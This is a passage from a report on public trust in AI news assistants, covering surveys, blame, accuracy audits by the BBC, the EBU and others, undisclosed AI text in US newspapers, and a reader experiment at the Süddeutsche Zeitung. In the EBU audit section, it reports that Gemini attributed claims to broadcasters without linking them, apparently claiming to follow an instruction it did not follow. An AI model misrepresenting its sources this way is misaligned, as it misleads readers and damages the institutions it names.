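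More people trusted the news than trusted ChatGPT in every country except Argentina, where 31% trusted the news and 37% trusted ChatGPT. In Denmark, 72% trusted the news and 32% trusted ChatGPT. In the UK, 45% trusted the news and 20% trusted ChatGPT.

People trusted AI answers in search results more than any named assistant. Of the 54% who had seen one in the past week, half trusted them and 20% distrusted them. Those who trusted them gave speed, convenience and the amount of material AI draws on as their main reasons. Some said they treated an answer about health or politics as a first pass and then looked elsewhere. The search company's reputation may also have helped, since the answers appear at the top of a page people have used for years, but Simon and colleagues didn't test this.

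People can rely on a company's product without thinking highly of the company. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons aren't fans of the big AI companies, and Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust AI's makers even less than AI itself. A company that people use but dislike has less reason to fear damage to its reputation, because it has little goodwill to lose and its customers stay for the convenience.

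### Health care, science and government

Surveys provide much less evidence about AI used under the names of other institutions. Simon and colleagues asked people whether AI would make their dealings with various groups better or worse. Subtracting the pessimists from the optimists gives a net score for each group.

Search engine companies scored highest at +26, followed by scientists at +22 and health care professionals at +18. Banks scored +6, and the police and other law enforcement scored +3. The news media scored −3, national governments −6, and politicians and political parties −13.

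The order roughly follows these groups' existing reputations, with doctors and scientists near the top and politicians at the bottom. A health service that puts its name on an AI tool probably starts with more goodwill than a ministry that does the same. The ministry's problem is more likely to be that people trust its tool too little.

But the question was about people's experience, which may improve just because a queue gets shorter, so search companies can lead the list even if nobody thinks their AI is especially truthful. Simon and colleagues also warn that few people have seen how institutions use AI, so the answers partly reflect popular culture and news coverage, which are more favourable to science than to politics. They asked about scientists, not universities, and about national governments as a whole, not a tax office or a weather service, though people who dislike their government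 may still believe its flood warnings.

### Who should prevent errors, and who is at fault

The theory of reputation suggests that misplaced blame weakens everyone's reason to be careful. The main evidence on whom people blame is BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025). Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 to 75 for the BBC in May 2025 and held six two-hour online workshops with 36 people. The BBC has an interest in the subject because AI assistants use its journalism and it wants them to be more accurate.

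Each respondent saw one of four real news summaries from leading AI assistants. One got facts wrong, one presented opinions as fact, one had faulty sources, and one added opinions that were not in the original reporting. Half the respondents also saw a note saying that journalists had checked the summary and naming the kind of error they found.

The BBC and Ipsos asked who should ensure that AI answers are accurate. Of the respondents, 36% named AI providers, 31% named the government or regulators, and 23% named news providers, on the grounds that news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name.

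When the BBC and Ipsos asked who was at fault for an error in an AI summary, 20% blamed the AI technology, 18% the companies that provide it, and 13% the news providers whose names appeared with the summary. Fewer people blamed the news provider for an error than thought it had a duty to prevent one.

These three shares add up to 51%. If each person gave one answer, about half chose somebody else, nobody, or "don't know," and news providers received about a quarter of the blame that went to the three. Under the earlier model, this would reduce the maximum an AI company will spend on accuracy by about a quarter.

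That may be too optimistic, because people who blame "the technology" may not blame any particular company. If only the 18% who blamed providers would ever take their business elsewhere, AI companies bear about a third of the blame, and their limit falls by almost two-thirds. Both calculations assume that blame leads to lost business at the same rate for everyone, which nobody has measured.

BBC and Ipsos found that 35% of UK adults "instinctively agree" that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. "Instinctively" refers to Ipsos' Binary Response Time method, which records how long people take to agree or disagree with a statement. An ordinary survey counts quick and slow agreement alike, but Ipsos treats a quick answer as closer to what a person really feels.

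A quick answer is reasonable evidence that an opinion comes easily to someone. It is weaker evidence of a hidden true opinion, because people also answer short or familiar statements quickly, and a slow answer may be better considered. The 35% is not comparable with the 23% and the 13%, because people were reacting to a single statement and could hold both the news source and the AI company responsible. "AI-generated news" is also ambiguous. Someone who pictures an article that a newspaper wrote with AI is right to hold the newspaper responsible, but may feel differently about a chatbot that misquotes the newspaper.

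The workshops help explain why people blame the cited outlet for an AI's errors. Participants used names, dates and links as quick signs that a summary was sound, so an error made them doubt the named source as well. One woman who saw the BBC listed beside a faulty summary said, "It almost makes me not want to believe the sources." Participants tended to fault the AI for a wrong date, but when an error changed the meaning of a story, as a misreported figure could, they began to doubt the named source more. If this holds beyond these 36 people, publishers get more of the blame for more serious mistakes.

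Some participants misunderstood who controls the wording. One thought journalists should review whatever the AI produces, adding that "it only takes a couple of minutes." A newspaper can review its own AI summaries but not the answers in which AI assistants cite it. Others recognised this, and one said that losing trust over such errors was "not really fair" to the BBC.

Holding a media company responsible for AI is fairer when the company uses the AI itself. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a separate study for the BBC from the same spring, found that 63% of UK adults look to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, though audiences still hold media brands directly responsible. It also found that 78% preferred online news written by people, and 43% said they would be more likely to trust AI in news if somebody fact-checked the output.

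Publishers can also see the link between their names and AI answers as a strength. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), a comment piece in the trade magazine *Press Gazette*, describes a survey showing that the credibility of AI answers depends on the outlets they cite. That would give AI companies a reason to cite good sources and perhaps to pay for them. But invented references also raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment, which is a reason for doubt.

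### What people say and what they do

The share of people who trust AI depends heavily on what pollsters ask. The figures below all come from the UK.

| What people said they trust | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News from AI chatbots | Reuters Institute, 2026 | 6% |
| ChatGPT | Simon and colleagues, 2025 | 20% |
| AI to produce accurate summaries of information | BBC and Ipsos, 2025 | Just over a third |
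| AI answers in search results, among people who had recently seen one | Simon and colleagues, 2025 | 40% |

The surveys differ in date and sample, but the sixfold gap between their results does not mean that the British public became six times more trusting. People asked about "news from AI chatbots" may think of politics and fake stories, while people asked about AI search answers may remember using one to find out when a shop closes. None of these figures shows whether a given person would believe an AI summary of a court case, or whether that belief would be justified.

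Surveys may also overstate how often people check AI content, because people like to appear careful. In BBC and Ipsos' survey, 64% instinctively agreed that it is important to watch out for errors in AI content, but only 38% instinctively said they would question what an AI summary told them. Both figures are self-reported, although BBC and Ipsos present the difference as a gap between what people say and what they do. The share who actually question a summary may be even lower than 38%. In the workshops, participants who had just learned of an error promised to check in future, but some went back to skimming when a later summary looked clean and cited familiar outlets. One man said that "most of us skim and don't notice small errors."

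Surveys of clicking have the same weakness. The Reuters Institute cautions that what people report may differ from what they do. In the Digital News Report, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Simon and colleagues' figure for AI search answers is 33%. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

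People also click links for reasons other than checking the answer. The most common reason chatbot users give is wanting more detail (51%), although they are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the story. Among people who had seen AI search answers, 46% of those who trusted them said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly out of doubt, those who distrusted the answers would click more often. Simon and colleagues suggest that readers who trust an answer go on to read more, or that readers who follow the links come to trust the answers because the sources support them.

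What people say they would do about AI errors should also be read with caution. After learning that summaries can contain errors, 45% of BBC and Ipsos' respondents said they would be less likely to ask generative AI about the news. 84% said errors of fact would have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary, and 76% said the same of sourcing errors. But Altay and Gilardi's participants were poor at predicting how AI labels would affect them. Weekly use of chatbots for news in the UK did not grow between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Digital News Report, but it did not grow in the United States, France or Germany either, so the errors that British audiences heard about are unlikely to be the reason.

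## Audits of AI output that carries a trusted name

Unlike surveys of how much people trust AI answers and AI news, audits measure how accurate that output is. Auditors have examined both answers that cite sources and published output.

### How journalists scored the answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is the largest audit in which working journalists assessed cited AI answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity gave free users no choice of model.

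All the broadcasters asked the same 30 questions, which came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Before each question, each broadcaster told the assistant to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Some added questions about local news. 271 journalists scored 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the local ones, without knowing which assistant had written each answer.

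The reviewers judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster, and gave enough context. On each point, they could report no issues, some issues or significant issues, or say that they didn't know. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

Significant issues appeared in 45% of answers, and 81% had at least a minor issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers.

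| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant lack of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 10% |

The 45% includes any answer with no link to a specific page, even if every word of it was true, because a missing link counted as a significant sourcing issue. 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link, and without Gemini the overall figure falls to about 34%. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, appeared in 20% of answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the four assistants.

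In 15% of the 2,221 answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's journalism, the AI assistant got something significantly wrong while citing the broadcaster. Perplexity attributed to Czech Radio the claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France segment as reporting on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It also listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, which damages a reputation for impartiality. In the BBC's audience research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors.

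The journalists also reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Ordinary readers will not do that, so most of these errors would probably never have been found without the audit.

### Objections to the method

The broadcasters were judging how AI companies use the broadcasters' own journalism, and they had something to gain from poor scores. They want more control over that use, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Journalists may also care about nuances that few readers would notice. For example, a reviewer at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source suggested he lacked "preparation."

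To limit this problem, the EBU had each broadcaster's project team recheck every issue its journalists had rated significant, to see whether the evidence supported the rating. This should have removed some unfair complaints.

The audit also had no comparison group, which is a harder problem to fix. It did not include answers written by journalists and scored blind by the same rules. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make errors of this kind, so without a human score, the audit can't show how much worse the assistants were than a newsroom.

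The instruction to use a broadcaster's reporting may also have caused some of the false attributions. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to RTVE" with no link to RTVE. No other assistant did so in more than 4%. The EBU suspects that Gemini was claiming to follow the instruction without doing so. For the audit, many broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off their websites. The audit therefore shows what assistants did with a broadcaster's journalism when told to use it. An ordinary user asking the same question might not have seen the broadcaster's name.

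Other choices made the test easier. The EBU did not use trick questions, and it had to choose the questions well in advance, so few were about breaking news, which is difficult for assistants.

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster scored about 120 answers to the shared questions, so chance would typically move its figure by up to nine points either way, too little to explain the gap. The assistants may have been worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have scored more strictly. The EBU did not design the audit to distinguish between these explanations.

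### Why 51% and 45% are not a trend

The BBC had published a smaller audit, *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants*, of the same four assistants in February 2025. In December 2024, it asked them 100 questions about the news, and 45 of its journalists reviewed the 362 answers. The journalists found significant issues in 51% of them. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors.

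The BBC also reported that 13% of the quotes taken from its articles were altered or missing from the article cited. It calculated this by dividing eight such quotes by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotes. An answer can contain several quotes, so the share of quotes that were wrong was probably lower. The figure is also imprecise as a share of answers, because with a sample of 62 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 23%. The EBU's larger audit found significant problems with quotes in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained any, which suggests that the BBC's figure was about right for answers.

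The changes were often small. For example, Perplexity quoted the family of the singer Liam Payne as remembering his "kind, loving, and brave soul," when they had written "kind, funny and brave soul." A reader would have no reason to doubt the altered version, and the BBC's name beside it would make it look as if it had been checked.

The fall from 51% to 45% comes from comparing one broadcaster with 22. The EBU also compared the BBC's results alone, and there the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. That drop is too large to be chance, but the two audits differed. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in its own audit and free ones in the joint audit, which may have hidden some improvement. The joint audit also had fewer breaking stories, which may have exaggerated the improvement. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from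 31% to 25%, which could be chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy at all.

The BBC's reviewers had often written the articles that the assistants cited, so they were well placed to spot distortions but perhaps also quick to take offence at them. In a small test, reviewers who scored the same answers agreed only moderately.

### Audits of newer models

These rates are for models that are now several generations old. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Other groups have since tested newer models with different methods.

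In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six models with web search switched on (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Every day for two weeks, they turned new articles from six of the BBC's regional services into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all, each asking for a detail such as a figure, a name or a place. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, which may have helped it slightly.

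These scores overstate how accurate the models are in everyday use, because a model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others. Suzgun and colleagues reran one day's questions without the options, and average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. Models also did much worse when a question contained a false detail, as a question from someone who half remembers a story might. Models that scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored 19% to 70% on these, and the most easily fooled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

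Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of the errors to the search step, where the model found nothing useful or found the wrong source. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a model found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. That answer was wrong about what the article said, though the figure may still have been accurate. Accuracy was lowest for the Hindi service, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five.

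An audit can find a much higher error rate when it scores complete answers than when it scores single facts. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Even if an assistant gets each fact right 98% of the time, about a third of its answers will contain at least one error if each answer states 20 facts and the errors are independent.

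NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested chatbots with deliberately false pro-China claims (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*). Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time, compared with 53% for seven Chinese ones. The Chinese chatbots scored badly mainly because they often refused to answer, which is unhelpful but does not mislead readers as a false answer would.

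| Audit | Tested or published | Products or models | What auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Tested December 2024 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Answers with any significant issue | 51% |
| EBU | Tested May–June 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot, Perplexity | Answers with any significant issue | 45% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Tested February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | Wrong multiple-choice answers | 4% to 31% |
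| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Election answers with a factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Lin and Blachez | Published August 2026 | Ten Western chatbots | Failures to debunk a false claim | 24% |

Since each audit counted something different, the last column cannot show whether assistants improved.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. AI summaries above search results called for more caution, depending on the product. The EBU had left Google's summaries out of its audit because they seldom appeared for current news questions. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact identified 39 major errors by chatbots in the first five months of a trial, though this is a count, not an error rate. Some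 chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. Institutions can therefore sometimes correct an AI answer by publishing material that the assistant can find.

### When the name appears, and when it does not

In Suzgun and colleagues' audit, models that cited sources more often were not always more accurate. GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth of six in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 85% and ranked third. Six models are too few to rule out a link, but a reader who took citations as a sign of quality would have chosen poorly among these models.

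The sources an AI system cites are also a poor guide to which outlets are reliable. Every question came from a BBC article, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 did so in 0.2% of answers. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, Grok 4 cited it in 28.5%, though it has no publicly known partnership with the BBC. The BBC tries to block AI companies from its website, and Suzgun and colleagues think the differences probably depend as much on which companies respect such blocks as on which search best. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC.

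A broadcaster that blocks AI companies keeps its name off some of their mistakes, but the assistants still answer users' questions from whatever other sources they can find. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) tested eight AI search tools on articles from 20 publishers and found that licensing deals with AI companies did not guarantee accurate citation.

Readers often see no outlet's name. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 Canadian news articles with web search on. Of the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian outlet, but only 28% named one in the text. The naming rate ranged from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. It rose to between 74% and 97% when they asked for sources directly, so the companies could make their models name sources more often. Bridgman and Owen used Claude, one of the tested models,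 throughout the research, including to help code the responses, but checked its work themselves.

When an AI answer names no source, the newspaper whose reporting it used escapes blame for errors. But the newspaper also can't build a reputation for accuracy with the answer's readers, because they don't know they are reading its work.

### AI text in American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran each one through Pangram, a program trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell them apart. Pangram estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text and labels the text human-written, AI-generated or mixed. "Mixed" means that some passages look human and others look AI-generated.

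Pangram flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The flag does not show how AI was used. A reporter may have asked it to polish two paragraphs, or an editor may have published an AI draft without changes.

Some of the study's co-authors work for Pangram, so its detector's error rate needs scrutiny. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags about one human-written news article in 100,000. Outside researchers found a rate of 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tested it on opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029, or 0.1%. At that rate it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the study's 186,507 articles, but it flagged about 17,000. Its error rate might be higher on formulaic local stories than on opinion columns in national papers.

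GPTZero, a rival detector, matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels and 78% of its "AI" labels in a sample of 1,000 articles. Russell and colleagues think the disagreements come from how the two programs treat mixed text. If GPTZero were always right and the same rates held across the whole collection, the AI share would still be between 8% and 9%, but many of the flagged articles would be different. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the label on any one article.

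AI use varied widely with size and ownership. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000, and 9.3% at smaller ones. The rate was above 15% at the chains Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and below 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns *The Washington Post*. Advance Publications used AI heavily for weather stories, 81% of which were flagged. Across all the newspapers, the rate was 8% for articles in English and 31% for those in other languages, mostly Spanish.

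This pattern fits the theory that publishers with more to lose are more careful, and that struggling local papers are the most tempted to replace reporters with AI. A simpler explanation is that large newspapers have enough staff to write their own stories. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it did not measure whether large papers check their AI text more thoroughly.

Over the same summer, Pangram flagged AI use in 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles at *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Many of the flagged pieces were by politicians, executives and scientists, while the papers' regular columnists almost never used AI. Readers who trust the *Times* for its reporting may also trust its opinion pieces, even when its reporters had no part in them.

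Readers can rarely tell when a newspaper article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed it. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed its use, and two prohibited it. If these articles are typical, readers can learn almost nothing from the absence of an AI disclosure.

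Russell and colleagues also fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. They found at least one made-up claim, such as an invented quote or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI-generated articles and 5% of the human-written ones.

If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 52 of every 1,000 articles are AI-generated, and 21 of those contain a made-up claim. About 909 are human-written, and 45 of those contain one. Leaving out the mixed articles, AI-generated articles account for about 5% of articles but about a third of those with made-up claims. Readers still encounter more made-up claims in human-written articles because there are so many more of them.

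The eightfold gap is probably not all due to AI. Pangram flagged more articles at small newspapers, which have fewer editors to catch anyone's mistakes. Comparing AI-generated and human-written articles from the same newspaper on the same subject would give a better estimate. Even so, 41% is far too high to assume that a newspaper's name means an editor has checked the AI text beneath it.

### Chatbots, summaries and audio that institutions run themselves

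Besides newspaper articles, publishers offer chatbots, summaries and audio versions of their stories, and public agencies offer assistants that answer questions about taxes or benefits. The audits of general assistants give some idea of where these tools are likely to fail.

Most of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' audit arose because the model found the wrong source or none. A newspaper that summarises its own article avoids this problem, because the software already has the right text. Of the questions left after excluding search failures and badly formatted answers, the models got about 2.5% wrong by misreading a source, overriding it or attaching a fact to the wrong person. If each fact in a ten-fact summary had that chance of being wrong, more than a fifth of summaries would contain an error. This estimate is rough, since newer models should do better and summarising differs from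 answering multiple-choice questions. But it suggests that publishers still need to check AI summaries of their own articles.

A chatbot that searches an institution's whole archive can also present old information as current. When the BBC asked for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2022 and reported that Nicola Sturgeon had "recently" launched a campaign as first minister, an office she had since left. In the EBU's audit, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way and cited a BBC article from 2006. Both pages were genuine BBC journalism. A newspaper's chatbot could make the same mistake with its own archive, as could a tax office's assistant if last year's rates are still on the website. The institution can at least remove or date its old pages, which an AI company cannot do for it.

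A public agency is also well placed to test its assistant, because many questions about its rules have a definite answer. It could have both the assistant and its staff answer a few hundred real questions from the public, then ask officials to score the answers without knowing who wrote which. The staff's answers would provide the human comparison that the EBU's audit lacked. Publishing the results would give people a better reason to trust the assistant than the agency's logo does.

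### Setting trust beside error

In May 2025, research by the BBC and Ipsos found that just over a third of UK adults trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. At about the same time, BBC journalists found significant inaccuracies in 25% of AI assistants' answers. Comparing these figures doesn't settle whether the public trusts AI too much or too little. One could argue that people are too trusting because a quarter of the answers had significant inaccuracies, or too suspicious because three-quarters did not.

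One figure is a share of people and the other a share of answers, so neither conclusion follows. It matters whether the people who trust AI are the ones who get the bad answers, which depends partly on what they ask. In the EBU's audit, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

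Suppose 100 people each read one AI answer, 35 of them believe it, and 25 of the answers are seriously wrong. The believers might mostly ask easy questions, or they might mostly ask about fast-moving politics.

| | Believers ask easy questions | Believers ask hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Believe a sound answer | 32 | 18 |
| Believe a wrong answer | 3 | 17 |
| Doubt a sound answer | 43 | 57 |
| Doubt a wrong answer | 22 | 8 |

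Both columns match the two averages exactly, but almost six times as many people are misled in the right-hand one. More generally, if a share t of people believe their answers and a share e of the answers are wrong, then

max(0, t + e − 1) ≤ share of people who believe a wrong answer ≤ min(t, e)

If t is 0.35 and e is 0.25, between 0 and 25 of the 100 people could be misled. Larger surveys and audits would give more precise estimates of t and e but would not narrow this range much.

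Recording both whether each person believed a particular answer and whether that answer was right would narrow the uncertainty about how well people tell sound answers from faulty ones. The BBC came close to collecting this data. Its journalists were scoring hundreds of answers at about the time of the Ipsos survey, but each person in the survey saw only one summary, already known to be faulty. If each person had seen a dozen of the scored answers, some sound and some not, the BBC could have calculated how much more often that person believed the sound ones. Someone who believes 80% of the sound answers and 80% of the faulty ones is not telling them apart, even if their average level of trust looks reasonable.

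Researchers could also show half the participants the same answers without the broadcaster's name. If the name raised belief in sound and faulty answers equally, it would make people more trusting without making them better at telling the two apart.

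## What care earned and what failures cost: field studies and cases

An error harms an institution only when readers, clients or business partners act in response. Most researchers ask people what they would do after an error, and very few record what people actually do. The best exception is a study at a German newspaper, which measured how much a good reputation helped the paper when readers learned about AI fakes in general.

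### A quiz at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested whether readers value a newspaper like the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ) more once they see how hard AI fakes are to spot. SZ is Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids, with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024, and is best known abroad for breaking the Panama Papers story about offshore finance. One of the four researchers works there as a data scientist.

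Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ invited its subscribers by email and 1% of its website visitors by pop-up to take a quiz, and 17,199 people took it. Half of them, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and tried to identify which ones AI had made. The other half saw real news photographs and tried to identify which countries they came from. Both groups spent about four minutes on an SZ picture quiz, so any later difference between them should come from the subject of the quiz.

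People got 28% of the AI quiz's questions right, compared with 88% for the quiz about countries. Each AI question had four possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 25%.

| Outcome | Without the AI quiz | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation (0 to 6) | About 5.5 | +0.22 |
| Trust in SZ (0 to 3) | 2.9 | −0.02 |
| Average trust in six outlets and platforms (0 to 3) | About 1.4 | −0.04 |
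| Visits to SZ per day, first three days | About 4.7 | +0.11 |
| Still subscribed after five months | About 96% | +1.1 percentage points |

Concern rose by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and average trust in the six outlets and platforms fell by 0.1. Trust in SZ fell by only about 0.06, equivalent to one reader in fifty rating the paper one point lower.

Daily visits rose by 2.5% over the first three days, or about one extra visit for every three readers. The increase then faded, and from the sixth day it was too small to distinguish from zero. The increase came from people who were already heavy SZ readers, while light readers' visits didn't change.

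The effect on subscriptions matters more to a publisher. Campante and colleagues followed about 6,200 people, and their averages imply that roughly 125 people in the control group had cancelled after five months, compared with 90 in the AI quiz group, a reduction they round to a third. They estimate the extra revenue at €456,000 a year, but this rests on a difference of about 35 people. With a sample of this size, the true gain in retention could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

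The timing is also odd, because visits rose at once and faded within days, while the difference in cancellations was not statistically significant after two months and grew until the fifth. The effect may have been delayed because subscribers had to wait for a paid period to end. Chance may also have played a part. *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, the trial's entry in a public registry, gave 22 April 2025 as its end date, about two months after the quiz. If the researchers kept counting because the early result was unclear, a difference was more likely to appear by chance.

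### How demand can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which readers want an outlet less as the variance of its reports, σ, grows. This variance measures how far the reports tend to stray from the truth. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of ordinary sources. A trustworthy outlet catches some of the fakes, so its variance grows by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1.

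Suppose SZ's variance is 1 and a social media feed's is 4. AI raises the feed's variance by 2, to 6, but raises SZ's by only 0.2, to 1.2, because SZ catches nine-tenths of the fakes. A reader should now trust both less, but she has more reason to choose SZ because its advantage has grown. An outlet that catches few fakes doesn't get this benefit, and in the model it may lose readers.

In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on catching fakes, and more misinformation generally leads them to spend more. This is more hopeful than the checking condition, which included only the losses that care avoids. If readers reward reliability when fakes are common, checking can be worth the expense even for a newspaper that would never have been caught publishing a fake.

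However, the experiment did not test that part of the model. SZ's checking was the same for both groups, and participants learned nothing from the quiz about how SZ guards against fakes. If SZ had quietly stopped checking the month before, the quiz would presumably have led to the same extra visits. The experiment measured how much SZ gained from a reputation it already had, and that gain depends on how careful SZ is only if readers can tell.

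Other evidence from the trial suggests that the difficulty of spotting fakes drove the effect. People who found the AI quiz hard increased their visits by about 0.12 a day, compared with 0.02 for those who didn't. Campante and colleagues caution that they did not assign difficulty at random. In the control group, people who found their quiz hard behaved no differently from the rest, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to bring readers back. The AI quiz also didn't make people read more articles about AI.

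### What one newspaper's readers can show

About 94% of quiz takers already subscribed to SZ, and they rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3. Almost half were 60 or older, although SZ's largest group of readers is between 40 and 60, according to beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*. These were loyal readers of a respected paper who chose to take its quiz, so we can learn a lot from the experiment about keeping subscribers but very little about winning new ones. The AI quiz made no difference to how much people told Campante and colleagues they would pay for news.

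A tabloid or a struggling local paper might not gain anything. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers rated their trust in the tabloid *Bild* at only about 0.8 out of 3, and the AI quiz lowered that rating too. Campante and colleagues could not see whether *Bild* lost visitors as a result.

The AI in the quiz was also someone else's, whereas the outlet in Toff and Simon's experiment lost trust when it disclosed its own use of AI. A newspaper that warns readers about AI fakes while publishing AI text might lose some of the benefit of the warning.

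The effect on attitudes may not last either. In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in SZ. By then, most readers may already have known that AI images are convincing.

A larger trial at SZ could show whether the effect on subscriptions is real. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025) describes an experiment with about 150,000 subscribers. One group got an email linking to an article and quiz on spotting fake videos, another got an email linking to a different SZ story, and the rest got no email. Each group is about sixteen times the size of the groups in the first trial's subscription data, so chance should matter much less. But the comparison includes subscribers who deleted the email unread, which will make any effect look smaller.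 The registry entry contains no results.

### Whom people blame when a machine errs

SZ's readers had not caught it making a mistake. Experiments suggest that a mistake hurts a company less when a machine makes it than when an employee does. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) told 403 people about a fictional investment company. When nothing had gone wrong, people liked the company about as much whether it relied on algorithms (5.55) or employees (5.31). After an error that lost customers money, the rating was 4.55 if an algorithm was responsible, a drop of 1.0 point, and 3.63 if a manager was, a drop of 1.7.

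In another experiment, 157 people read that a fictional electronics retailer had offended customers with a charity campaign that called Covid-19 "the Chinese Virus." They could then give part of their pay, up to 150 cents, to the World Health Organization through the retailer. Those told that an algorithm had designed the advertisement gave 21 cents on average, while those told that managers had designed it gave 8 cents.

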